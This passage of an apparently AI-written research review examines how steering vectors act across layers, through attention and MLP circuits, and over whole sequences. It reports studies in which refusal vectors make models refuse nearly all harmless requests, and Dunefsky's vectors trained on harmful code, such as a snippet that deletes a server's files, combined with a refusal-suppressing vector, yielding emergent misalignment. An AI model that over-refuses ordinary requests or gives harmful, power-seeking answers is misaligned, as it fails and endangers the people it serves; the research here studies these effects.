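Different directions can have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors at each of layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to the ones before it. Accuracy fell with every additional vector. They conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

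Results from Cai and colleagues weaken this argument. They trained a series of perpendicular vectors on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a science benchmark, steering several layers at once. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%, so perpendicular vectors can sometimes have nearly the same effect.

Sinii and colleagues then compared the average change that each layer's vector caused at Qwen's output. The changes from any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, with somewhat closer agreement within layers 0 to 17 and within layers 18 to 26. Their cosine similarity with the change from the last layer's vector was only about 0.21.

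The vectors added at earlier layers therefore change the logits in a similar way on average, and this average change differs from the last-layer vector's push towards "To". A fixed vector added at the last layer could produce the same average change, but training there produced a different vector. The average change therefore probably works less well without the part that varies with context. Adding only the average change at the last layer would test this.

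### Distilled vectors also weaken near the output

Cai and colleagues trained each teacher with reinforcement learning, starting from the model they later steered. They then froze the original model and jointly trained one fixed vector at each of layers 5 to 20 to match the teacher. For Qwen3-4B, this meant training only 40,960 parameters. On most of their tasks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain.

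In one version, the steered model learned from text it had generated. In another, it learned to predict the teacher's responses, which is language modelling on those responses. Both versions recovered a similar share of the gain, so language modelling can find vectors that reproduce most of what reinforcement learning adds, although reinforcement learning had already shaped the teacher's responses.

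The vectors worked much worse when the teacher was not a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, did better, and training all the weights did best. Unlike a fixed vector, both methods can make a different correction for each input. Cai and colleagues think corrections need to vary more with the input when the teacher differs more from the student.

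They then steered one layer at a time. Vectors at low and middle layers worked well, while those near the output stopped improving early in training. Training the same late layer with LoRA, or training all its weights, still worked, so the problem lies in using a fixed vector there.

Early and late vectors received gradients of similar size, so weak training signals don't explain the difference. In Qwen3-4B, the late vectors also moved the average hidden state at the next layer further, relative to its length, than the early vectors did, so they weren't too small to matter.

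*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a similar pattern for conversational style, which has no checkable answers. The researchers tested a role vector at layers 1 to 31, and a judge model rated the responses for brevity, informality and the pacing of information. The vector worked best at layers 11 to 13. From layer 19 onwards, raising the steering factor from 0.1 to 0.3 improved the scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them.

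### Letting the strength vary by token

If late vectors fail because they push equally hard at every token, allowing the strength to vary should help. Cai and colleagues tested this by replacing the fixed vector with

h → h + b σ(a·h)

Here a and b are trained vectors, and σ turns the product a·h into a strength between 0 and 1. The direction b is the same at every token, but its strength can vary from one token to the next.

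This improved performance at all four late layers they tested and brought the model's output closer to the teacher's. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not produce the improvement. A constant multiple of b is another fixed vector, so the control mainly rules out that the extra parameters helped by making training easier.

Cai and colleagues' theory helps explain why varying the strength matters. For small changes, each context x has a best correction Δ(x), the change to the hidden state that would bring the output closest to the teacher's. If the output is equally sensitive to such changes in every context, the best fixed vector is the average correction μ. The share of the required correction that it recovers is

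ρ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + average of ‖Δ(x) − μ‖²)

where the lengths count each direction according to its effect on the output. Suppose the model needs a push of size 1 towards "Wait" at one token in ten and no push elsewhere. The average correction is 0.1, so ‖μ‖² is 0.01. The average squared deviation from it is 0.09, which gives ρ = 0.01/0.10, or 10%. A token-dependent strength could recover all of it by switching on only where the model needs the push.

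The learned strengths fit this example. They clustered around 0 and 1 near the output but were spread across the whole range at lower layers. However, the theory doesn't predict that fixed vectors always get worse with depth. Also, ρ measures the fit to the teacher's output, not the share of the teacher's accuracy gain.

Cai and colleagues also compared the gradients that individual tokens produced for the vector during training. The average cosine between these gradients was about 0.019 at low and middle layers but 0.14 near the output. The gradients were therefore more aligned at the layers where fixed vectors worked worst, which again suggests that the timing of steering matters. Direction matters as well, because an average of 0.14 is still low and results improved further when they allowed 16 directions instead of one.

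In an earlier experiment by Sinii and colleagues, steering every layer didn't always remove this limit. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 79.9% with vectors at every layer, 85.4% with LoRA and 86.5% with full training. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors matched full training and beat LoRA by about two points, so fixed vectors are evidently enough for some combinations of model and task.

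Varying the steering strength by token makes the effect depend on context but doesn't make it sequence-level. At the last layer, b still favours the same tokens every time, and only the strength of the effect changes. For example, a vector could be trained to promote "Wait" after a doubtful calculation without affecting the tone or structure of the response.

### Readable vectors that steer less well

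Cai and colleagues also measured how widely each vector spreads its direct effect over the vocabulary. They applied the logit lens, converted the scores into probabilities and computed the normalised entropy, which is 1 if every token has the same probability and 0 if one token has a probability of 1.

Random directions had an average normalized entropy of 0.9498, equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 80,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000. Vectors at low and middle layers had similar entropy, and from layer 2 to layer 20 their top tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments and symbols. From about layer 26, entropy fell below the random average, and the top tokens increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively".

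So the vectors were easier to read in the layers where they steered less well. Words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" plausibly help a model reconsider its reasoning, but only at certain points. A vector added in a late layer promotes these words at every token, whereas if it is added earlier, the remaining layers can respond to it differently depending on the context.

The evidence that middle-layer vectors have context-dependent effects is that performance drops when the vector is added near the output and improves when its strength varies. The diffuse logit-lens readings don't prove this, because a vector that acts as a fixed offset can also look random through the logit lens.

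For tasks with one-word answers, how readable the answer is in a layer's hidden states may be a better guide to where steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reads a model's hidden states with the logit lens and uses the accuracy of those readings to predict where difference-in-means vectors will work. The researchers tested the method on five models and 24 controlled families of tasks, all of which had a single next token as the answer. Pushing the model towards the right word can be enough for such tasks, but a long solution needs different words at different points.

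### Depth and the preference-trained vectors

These results make it plausible that a middle-layer vector could have sequence-level effects, but they don't show that preference training produces such vectors. Cai and colleagues say they haven't tested their findings on reinforcement learning from human feedback or on open-ended generation. Getting an answer right also differs from working a concept such as gambling into a response, because a vector may score well on the second task just by favouring certain words throughout.

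Wu and colleagues trained both RePS and language-modelling vectors at two depths, so their benchmark scores provide a little direct evidence. If RePS vectors contain a sequence-level component that language-modelling vectors lack, their advantage should be smaller at the later layer, where fewer layers remain to act on that component.

RePS's lead over language modelling does shrink at later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it falls from 14% of the language-modelling score at layer 10 to 7% at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9B, it falls from 13% at layer 20 to 8% at layer 31. But the leads at the later layers are smaller than the largest difference between repeated runs. Even if RePS vectors were better for some other reason, their advantage might also be larger at the layers where steering works best.

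The language-modelling vectors also scored lower at the later layer, by 14% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one. This suggests that they too depend on what later layers do. If they worked only by directly making particular words more likely, having fewer layers after them should have made little difference to their scores.

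## Which parts of the network carry the vector's effect?

Moving a vector from layer to layer shows that the layers after it matter, but not how they process it. Cheng and colleagues traced this processing for one behaviour, refusal, and compared vectors found by difference-in-means, language modelling and preference training. Of the published studies covered here, theirs comes closest to directly comparing the two training objectives.

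Cheng and colleagues added all three vectors at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B, at every prompt and response token. In a third model, Qwen 3 8B, they used only the difference-in-means vector. Their preference objective was the half of RePS that trains with the vector added, without the suppression term. The unsteered models refused at most 1% of harmless requests, and adding any of the vectors raised this to at least 97%. They also tested the vectors with the opposite sign, and some of their averages include those tests.

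### Tracing the effect through a whole response

The input to each block is the residual stream, a sum of earlier outputs, so the network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge is the contribution one node's output makes to another node's input. A head has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. A vector added at layer 15 of Gemma can affect 8,790 edges, and one added at layer 20 of Qwen can affect 195,865.

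Activation patching measures how much an edge between two nodes matters by swapping the contribution it carries and seeing how the output changes. Researchers usually run the model on two slightly different prompts and copy activations from one run to the other. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the model on the same text with and without the vector. To swap an edge, they gave one node the steered version of another node's output and left everything else unsteered.

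The score for each swap is the difference between two logits. If the steered model would write "I" at some position and the unsteered model would write "Sure", the score is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". Suppose this score is −4 without steering and 6 with steering. If swapping one edge raises the score from −4 to −3.5, that edge has an effect of 0.5.

Earlier patching methods dealt with a single predicted token. To cover a whole response, Cheng and colleagues scored each position where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens, then averaged the scores. They gave both models the same preceding text at each position, using both steered and unsteered responses.

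Running the model separately for every edge would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. For an edge from node A to node B, the estimate is

(A's steered output − A's unsteered output) · g

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to B's input, averaged over ten steering strengths up to full strength. They then tested the estimates by running the model. They kept only the highest-scoring edges, called a circuit, and set all the others to their unsteered values. If the score in the example rose from −4 to 4.5, the circuit would recover 8.5 of the 10 points, or 85% of the steering effect.

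### Different vectors use the same edges

For the difference-in-means vector, 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The remaining edges recovered almost none of it. The preference-trained vector needed a somewhat larger circuit than the language-modelling vector (16,500 edges versus 12,000 in Llama).

The circuits of different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the edges would overlap by about 10%. When Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector but let it act only through the edges in another vector's circuit, most of the effect remained. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

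All this happened even though the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. The next table shows where the most important edges led (the top 100 in Gemma and the top 1,000 in Llama).

| Where the edge leads | Gemma, language modelling | Gemma, preference | Llama, language modelling | Llama, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries or keys | 0% | 1% | 7.6% | 10.8% |
| Attention values | 12% | 13% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
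| MLP blocks | 57% | 48% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Output logits | 31% | 38% | 8.3% | 8.9% |

In both models, slightly fewer of the important edges lead straight to the output for the language-modelling vector than for the preference-trained one. We would expect more if language modelling produced a vector that pushed directly towards words. The preference-trained vector has a few more edges into queries and keys, which would fit a greater role for context, but in Gemma the difference is a single edge. With only one vector per objective in each model, differences this small could come from the random seed.

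The vectors could share edges and still do different things, because an edge carries a long list of numbers and two vectors can send different information along it. Some edges may also matter for almost any vector added at that layer. Comparing against random circuits doesn't rule this out, because most edges in those circuits probably don't matter for any vector. A vector for an unrelated concept would be a better control. If its circuit also overlapped with the others by 90%, the overlap among the refusal vectors' circuits would be weak evidence that those vectors work alike.

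### Why attention patterns may matter little

Few of the top edges lead to queries or keys, and the arithmetic of attention suggests why. Attention weights sum to one, so, as with Qwen's second-to-last-layer vector, a vector added at every position contributes the same amount whatever the attention pattern. If M is the matrix that turns a hidden state into what the head passes on, that contribution is αMv. Sinii and colleagues derived this result without normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues extended it to include normalisation, which divides each steered hidden state by its size rⱼ. (It also rescales each coordinate by a learned weight, which we can absorb into M.) If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the contribution at position i becomes

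α (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ/rⱼ) Mv

The contribution's direction is still fixed, but its size now depends on where the head attends. If two positions have states of sizes 50 and 100, attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scale the contribution by 0.017. Reversing the weights, so that the head attends mostly to the larger state, lowers this factor to 0.013, a drop of about a quarter.

This result depends on adding v at every position. If v is added only at some positions, the head contributes αMv multiplied by the total attention those positions receive, so the attention pattern matters a great deal. This is the case for the vectors that Bao and colleagues added to only four prompt tokens.

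Steering could also change the attention pattern itself. Before the softmax, the score for position j is the product of a query and a key. Suppose that steering adds a fixed vector ρ to every query and κ to every key:

(qᵢ + ρ)·(kⱼ + κ) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·κ + ρ·kⱼ + ρ·κ

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax and only ρ·kⱼ can redirect attention. This analysis again leaves out normalisation, as well as the positional information these models build into queries and keys.

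Changing attention patterns alone can be enough to steer a model. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) added difference-in-means vectors only to the queries, which affect the model's output only through attention patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised a truthfulness score from 46.1 to 66.1. Most of the steering effect disappeared when they removed the vectors' components along the main directions in which keys differ. They left vectors in the residual stream to future work because those change queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once.

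### Freezing attention

Cheng and colleagues tested a difference-in-means vector in the residual stream. Before generating each token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and stored its attention weights. They then ran the steered model with those weights, so the vector could not affect where any head attended. In other tests, they kept the attention values the same as in the unsteered model, or removed only the vector itself from the inputs to the values or MLP blocks.

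The table shows the share of harmless requests each model refused. The last column shows the average loss of steering performance across the three models, with the vector applied in both directions.

| What the vector could not affect | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal steering) | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
| Attention values, by any route | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00% |
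| Attention values, directly | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00% |
| MLP blocks, directly | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

The losses show that the vector's effect depends heavily on what attention heads pass on and very little on changes in where they attend. Removing v itself from the values caused nearly three quarters as much loss as freezing the values entirely. The losses add up to well over 100%, so they are not separate shares of the effect.

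The vector can therefore cause a refusal without rerouting information between positions. Its effect can still depend on context, because the heads still combine information from different positions with their usual weights, and the MLP blocks are nonlinear. Suppose an MLP unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If steering raises the input by 0.6 everywhere, the output doesn't change where the input was 0.2, rises by 0.3 where it was 0.7, and rises by 0.6 where it was 1.5.

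This narrows down where a sequence-level effect could come from. The direct path adds only a fixed offset. Part of what the later blocks add is also nearly fixed, because each head adds αMv in the same direction at every position. When that addition goes straight to the output, it favours the same tokens every time. Any dependence on context must come from the MLP blocks, normalisation, changes in attention weights, or later heads passing on the differences these create. About half of the top edges lead to MLP blocks, whose role Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely.

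### Words that appear only after attention

The fixed vector Mv that each head adds, which Cheng and colleagues call a steering value vector, can also be read with the logit lens. Normalisation changes only the vector's size, so its ranking of tokens is the same for every prompt.

Some unreadable steering vectors become readable after passing through a single attention head. The language-modelling vector for Gemma has top tokens such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After it passes through one head in layer 16, about half of the top 20 tokens are forms of "prohibit" or "forbid". A head in layer 23 instead produces "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. The difference-in-means vector for Llama is also unreadable, but one head in layer 15 turns it into "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot".

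Other readings are less clear. Another important head in Gemma gives mostly unrelated fragments, including "never" and "malignant". Cheng and colleagues also don't report what random vectors would give. The layer-16 reading is more convincing because the same head gives words for prohibition with all three vectors.

The readings also differ between the objectives. In Gemma, a head in layer 25 gives words related to harm for the difference-in-means and preference-trained vectors, but none of these words are in the top 100 for the language-modelling vector. The language-modelling vector is also the one whose own tokens are unreadable, although it should be the more readable one if its objective produced vectors close to particular words. However, the logit lens may be unreliable at layer 15 of 26.

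Even so, a single fixed matrix inside an attention head can evidently turn an unreadable vector into a list of related words.

### Most coordinates are unnecessary

Cheng and colleagues next tested how much of each vector they could delete. They computed the average gradient of the refusal score for every coordinate, then set the coordinates with low gradients to zero. They could remove about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen while keeping most of the effect. With 84% of its coordinates removed, the difference-in-means vector still made Gemma refuse 99.5% of harmless requests. Removing the same number at random lowered the refusal rate to 12.5%.

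A different trained vector was more robust to random coordinate removal in each model, so this robustness evidently isn't a general property of either training objective. In Gemma, the preference-trained vector still caused refusals 98.5% of the time with 81% of its coordinates removed, while the language-modelling vector did so only 10% of the time with 75% removed. In Llama, after similar removals, the language-modelling vector caused refusals 88% of the time and the preference-trained vector 44%.

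The coordinates left after the gradient-based removal overlapped between vectors far more than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the methods converge on a shared set of important dimensions. The overlap may partly reflect how they selected the coordinates, since the gradient measures how sensitive the model's refusal score is to each coordinate, regardless of the vector's value there. Many of the same coordinates could therefore remain in vectors that have little in common, with different values in each.

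### Why the cosines differ from those in the RePS paper

Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarities between RePS and language-modelling vectors for the same concept, whereas Cheng and colleagues found modest ones. Cheng and colleagues' range of 0.10 to 0.42 includes pairs with the difference-in-means vector, which Wu and colleagues left out. Those pairs may account for the lowest values, and so for part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues also describe their similarities only as "high" and give the values in a plot. Still, even at a similarity of 0.42, only 18% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

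The form of the preference loss could explain much of the rest, though this is conjecture. RePS behaves much like language modelling when the weight β⁺ is large, and β⁺ depends on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the unsteered model. Cheng and colleagues multiplied this gap by 0.02 for the Gemma vector and by 0.00001 for the Llama vector. β⁺ stays at 1 unless the scaled gap is larger than 1, which requires a gap above 50 in Gemma and above 100,000 in Llama. The Llama vector was therefore almost certainly trained with a weight of 1, which gives the rejected response much more influence than a large weight would.

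In the earlier example with responses of 20 and 30 tokens, the original weight gave coefficients of 0.75 for the preferred response and 0.033 for the rejected one. With β⁺ = 1, they would be 0.05 and 0.033. The preference vector would then be more likely to differ from a vector trained on the preferred response alone.

The amount of training also differed. For Gemma, Cheng and colleagues selected a preference-trained vector after one pass through the data and a language-modelling vector after eight, with different random seeds. For Llama, the numbers were two and nine. On the same Gemma model, Wu and colleagues had given RePS more passes than language modelling, with the same seed for both. If the vectors started from random values, the preference-trained ones may have retained much of those values after one or two passes.

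The data also differed. Wu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of concepts, many defined by vocabulary, and used responses written by another model, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied one behaviour and used text generated by the models they steered. Layer depth is a less likely explanation, at least for Gemma, because layer 15 lies between the two layers Wu and colleagues used.

The deletion results suggest how two vectors could have a low cosine but similar effects. Suppose two vectors agree exactly on 15% of their squared length and are unrelated in the rest. Their cosine would be 0.15, but they would steer in much the same way if the shared part produced nearly all of the effect. This is only an illustration, because Cheng and colleagues measured which coordinates the vectors shared, not how closely the values in those coordinates agreed.

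### How well does refusal test the suggestion?

Cheng and colleagues found that vectors trained with language modelling and preference objectives depend on largely the same parts of the network, despite the vectors' low cosine similarity. This is evidence against a difference in kind between the objectives. If language modelling produced directions that favour particular words and preference training produced directions that organise a response, we would expect them to depend on different parts.

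But the objectives have little opportunity to differ on refusal. Once an answer begins "I cannot", the model will usually complete the refusal by itself, so a vector that changed only the opening could succeed. The test for harmless requests would not detect this, because it checks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Cheng and colleagues also trained both vectors on only the first 64 tokens of 512-token responses, because this worked much better. Preference training therefore had almost no chance to learn the structure of a long answer.

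The vector seems to influence more of a refusal in some models than in others. For the difference-in-means vector, each induced refusal provided at most about 11 scored positions in Llama and 23 in Qwen, but about 98 in Gemma. The predictions of the steered and unsteered Gemma models may therefore have continued to differ well after the opening words, which makes Gemma's shared circuits better evidence about longer text.

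The training data could have made the vectors more alike. Cheng and colleagues generated part of it by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector, and both trained vectors learned from that text. The circuits may overlap less for vectors trained on independent text, or for a concept such as gambling that has to reappear throughout an answer.

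## Can one fixed vector control a whole sequence?

A sequence-level vector is fixed, but it has to change many successive tokens in different ways. Several years before the RePS paper, researchers tested whether one vector can do this.

### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a vector could make a frozen model write one particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector z and used gradient descent to maximise

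Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

Researchers trained a vector, z, using the language-modelling objective on a single text. They then gave the model only a start token and z, and had it choose the most probable token at each step. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a retrospective on this research, z counts as a steering vector for a sentence only if the model reproduces the sentence exactly. This definition is much stricter than the current one.

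Subramani and colleagues tested 256 sentences, each up to 128 words long, from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They scored the results with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. An exact copy scores 100. Layers are numbered from 0, and a dash means they report no score.

| Where they added the vector | At every step | At the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 33.99 | – |
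| Layer 6, after attention | 100.00 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP block | 100.00 | 99.25 |
| Last layer, after attention | 86.04 | – |
| Last layer, after the MLP block | 6.29 | – |
| Directly before the unembedding matrix | 6.72 | – |

In the last two rows, the vector acts as a fixed logit offset, or very nearly one, and recovery fails almost completely. The learning rates for those two scores differed by a factor of 100, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the failure.

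A fixed offset fails when it would have to favour a word at one position and disfavour it at another. For example, suppose the target sentence is "In her coffee she put salt, and on her eggs she put sugar." The unsteered model prefers "sugar" to "salt" by 3 in log-odds after "coffee she put", and "salt" to "sugar" by 2 after "eggs she put". The offset would have to favour "salt" by more than 3 to get "salt" first and favour "sugar" by more than 2 to get "sugar" second, which no single offset can do.

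If the two words swap positions, any offset between those limits works, because the model's own predictions already put them in the right order. So a fixed offset can make the words in a sentence more likely, but their order has to come from the model. A long sentence contains many such pairs, and a single wrong word changes the context for every later prediction.

A vector added earlier can avoid this limit. Even one MLP block raises the score in the last layer from 6.29 to 86.04. But training doesn't always use this capacity. The reinforcement-learning vector for Qwen's second-to-last layer also passed through an MLP block, and it still acted mostly like a fixed offset.

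The scores from adding the vector only at the first step are even stronger evidence. A vector added only at the start token can directly affect only the first word. It can influence later words only through attention or through the words already written, yet recovery was still almost perfect.

Adding the vector to the input embeddings worked badly, although the whole network could still process it. Subramani and colleagues suspect this is because embeddings hold only low-level information. But when they supplied one trained vector as an extra input position, recovery on the book sentences was 81.7, and with ten vectors it was 98.7. The model can evidently use a vector supplied at the input, so the trouble may come from adding the same vector to every word's embedding.

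### Why recovering a sentence is not control

The vector has plenty of room to store a sentence. Specifying 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 2,000 bits, and the vector's 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 12,288. When Subramani and colleagues reduced the vector to 384 numbers, the score fell to 83.29, and with 192 it fell to 43.43.

To test for pure memorisation, they also trained vectors on shuffled book sentences and on random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences and worst for the random tokens, so the vectors rely partly on what the model has learned about ordinary text.

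Even so, each vector produces one fixed text. Controlling a property such as formality means producing different text for different prompts, and these experiments used no prompts. The vector's effect depends on how much of the sentence the model has already written, but there is no evidence that the effect would carry over to another sentence.

Subramani and colleagues came closer to controlling a general property when they tested sentiment. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the result to the vector for a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Other sentences lost their content. One about finding good local spots while travelling became "it was always going to be a long time."

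These vectors were added only at the first step, so the sentiment difference can't have directly raised the logit of "tasty" five words later. Yet often only an adjective changed in the output. A vector can therefore act through the context and still change little more than one word.

### A vector trained on one piece of code

Vectors trained on a single example can also affect text that has little to do with that example. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for the code of a web server and trained four vectors, each to make the model continue with a different harmful snippet. One snippet deletes all the server's files.

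He trained each vector to give the snippet a set probability instead of the highest possible one, because this seemed to produce more general behaviour. The vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so he added a second vector that suppresses refusals. He then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a judge model rated the answers.

With both vectors, the model was much more likely to give harmful answers than either control, the unsteered model or the model with the anti-refusal vector alone. When he asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, "suppress" appeared in 3 to 19 of 100 answers, depending on the harmful-code vector, and in none from either control. The second control was needed because the anti-refusal vector caused some changes by itself. "Nurturing" appeared in 26 of 100 answers about gender roles with that vector alone, and in 2 to 33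 when he also added a harmful-code vector.

There is no obvious reason why an offset that favoured the words of a code snippet would produce plans for suppressing dissent. This doesn't completely rule out a fixed offset, because an offset covers the entire vocabulary and one snippet constrains only a small part of it. The four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37 with each other, which is far above chance in 5,120 dimensions but too low for them to have converged on one direction for harmful behaviour.

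Dunefsky tested only one vector at different strengths. Words related to general harm were most common at lower strengths, while at higher strengths the answers to the same question turned to code and hacking. He tentatively suggests that weak steering brings out only what fits the question, whereas strong steering overrides it. If so, very strong steering may mainly show what a vector was trained on, which is another reason for caution about the RePS and language-modelling samples at α = 40.

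### Choosing a rhyme one line ahead

Rhyme tests coordination well because the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and steered the rhyme of the second line. They added a difference-in-means vector (for example, between lines ending in "-ight" and lines ending in "-ing") at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

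After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with the vector. The vector also changed several words before the rhyme, making "light" a natural ending.

Maar and colleagues tested this more systematically. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. The model chose the target rhyme for steered lines about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the earlier words in the steered lines led the model towards the new rhyme.

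Steering the last word worked in all 23 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In most of them, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the models normally produced any rhyme. These results may slightly overstate how well steering works, because Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position with the largest effect for each model and pair of rhymes.

Maar and colleagues also traced the effect in Gemma-2-9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the prediction only at certain positions, usually near the end of that line. The researchers measured the heads' contribution with activation patching. In one couplet, steering changed the logit difference between the steered and unsteered continuations from −2.6 to 5.48. Patching in only these two heads' steered outputs raised it to 4.61, 89%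 of the full effect. In three other couplets, the two heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93% of the effect.

A fixed logit offset applied at the end of the first line could not select the couplet's rhyme. The rhyme vectors meet both criteria for being sequence-level, context-dependence and coordination. They came from averaging activations, without preference training. However, the couplet already called for a rhyme, so the vector only had to select which one.

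### Steering only at the start of an answer

Length and format are easier to measure than rhyme, but they are weaker tests of sequence-level control. An offset on the end-of-message token can lengthen a response, as may have happened with the tutor vector, and an offset on the bullet symbol could produce lists. Length measurements can also be distorted, because pushing towards verbosity can make more reasoning traces fail, and failed traces can be unusually long. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which built a vector from verbose and terse answers to the same prompts, therefore excluded failed traces from the length measurement and counted them separately.

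Format is a better test when the steering stops long before the formatted text begins. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied existing steering directions only for a short span starting at the final prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout the answer, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked when the model had to reason before giving its final answer in a particular format. The vector's influence must have reached that answer through attention or through the text the model had already written.

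The second route, through the generated text, limits what we can conclude from these results. If steering makes the model begin with "I will answer in the required format", the rest may follow from that sentence. A vector that only affected the first few words could have a lasting effect, similar to the effect of "To" with the mathematics vector in Qwen. Removing the vector's influence from the stored hidden states after the first few tokens, while keeping the text, would separate the two routes.

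Zhu and Zhu also show mathematically how changing one existing token could have the same effect as adding a prompt token. Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 3, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and would give an added instruction token a weight of 1. A single token with a weight of 4 could replace both if its value were three quarters of the prompt token's value plus one quarter of the instruction token's. Moving the prompt token's hidden state a quarter of the way towards the instruction token's produces that value. The weight can then be set to 4 separately, if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value.

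The vector matches the instruction's effect exactly at the attending position used to calculate it and at other positions with suitable queries. At the remaining positions, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the suitable ones. A longer instruction can leave fewer queries for which the match is exact. The proof shows how one vector could act like an instruction inside an attention head. It doesn't show that one vector can replace an instruction throughout a model or across prompts, because it covers attention at only one layer, holds the other hidden states fixed, and requires a vector that depends on the prompt.

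Bao and colleagues added language-modelling vectors to only four prompt tokens. These vectors fit this account because they act mainly by changing the keys and values that later tokens attend to. In Qwen2.5-32B, such vectors could stay effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

Brief steering can still be strong, though. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used steering factors of up to 50 for a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, compared with up to 5 when steering all prompt tokens. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80 and 5. Zhu and Zhu also find conditions under which a strong push at one position approximates weaker pushes at several. A fair comparison between brief and continuous steering therefore has to vary strength as well as duration.

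### Where one vector falls short

These successes involve particular sentences, rhymes or formats. A vector for a general property of writing should work across many tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this with 36 stylistic traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using difference-in-means vectors made from responses to short questions, with and without each trait.

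Bullet points, step-by-step structure, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the easiest traits to steer in both models. Rhyming structure, screenplay style and question-and-answer structure were among the hardest. A fixed offset could plausibly produce bullets or capitals, whereas rhyme needs particular words at particular positions. But this difference doesn't explain every result, because third-person perspective also steered poorly, even though an offset favoring third-person pronouns should help produce it.

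The poor result for rhyme doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues' findings. Their models were already writing couplets, and the vector changed which sound the second line ended on. Subbiah and colleagues tried to use vectors to make ordinary answers rhyme, which is much harder.

Many vectors also worked less well when Subbiah and colleagues moved from the short questions to writing summaries and emails. Second-person narrative and header structure became much weaker in both models, while tweet style became stronger. The researchers had tuned each vector's layer and strength on the short questions, and they used a different judge and scale for the summaries and emails, which may explain some of the change. Still, a vector that encoded a style independently of the task should have transferred more consistently.

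Combining two vectors reduced the average expression of the traits by 20 to 40 points out of 100 in Qwen and by 16 to 26 in Llama, depending on the method. The method that preserved the traits best in Llama had an average coherence score of 56, below the threshold of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues set. With four vectors, most methods left little or no sign of the traits in the summaries and emails. This may be partly because some methods average the vectors, which leaves each of the four at a quarter of its strength.

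Unreliable effects also occur within a single task. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of the intended effect. Vectors worked better when the activation differences in their training pairs pointed in similar directions. Adding a fixed offset can have opposite effects on different prompts, as with the questions about Paris, and an effect that changes sign in this way isn't control.

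### General preferences and a vector that adapts

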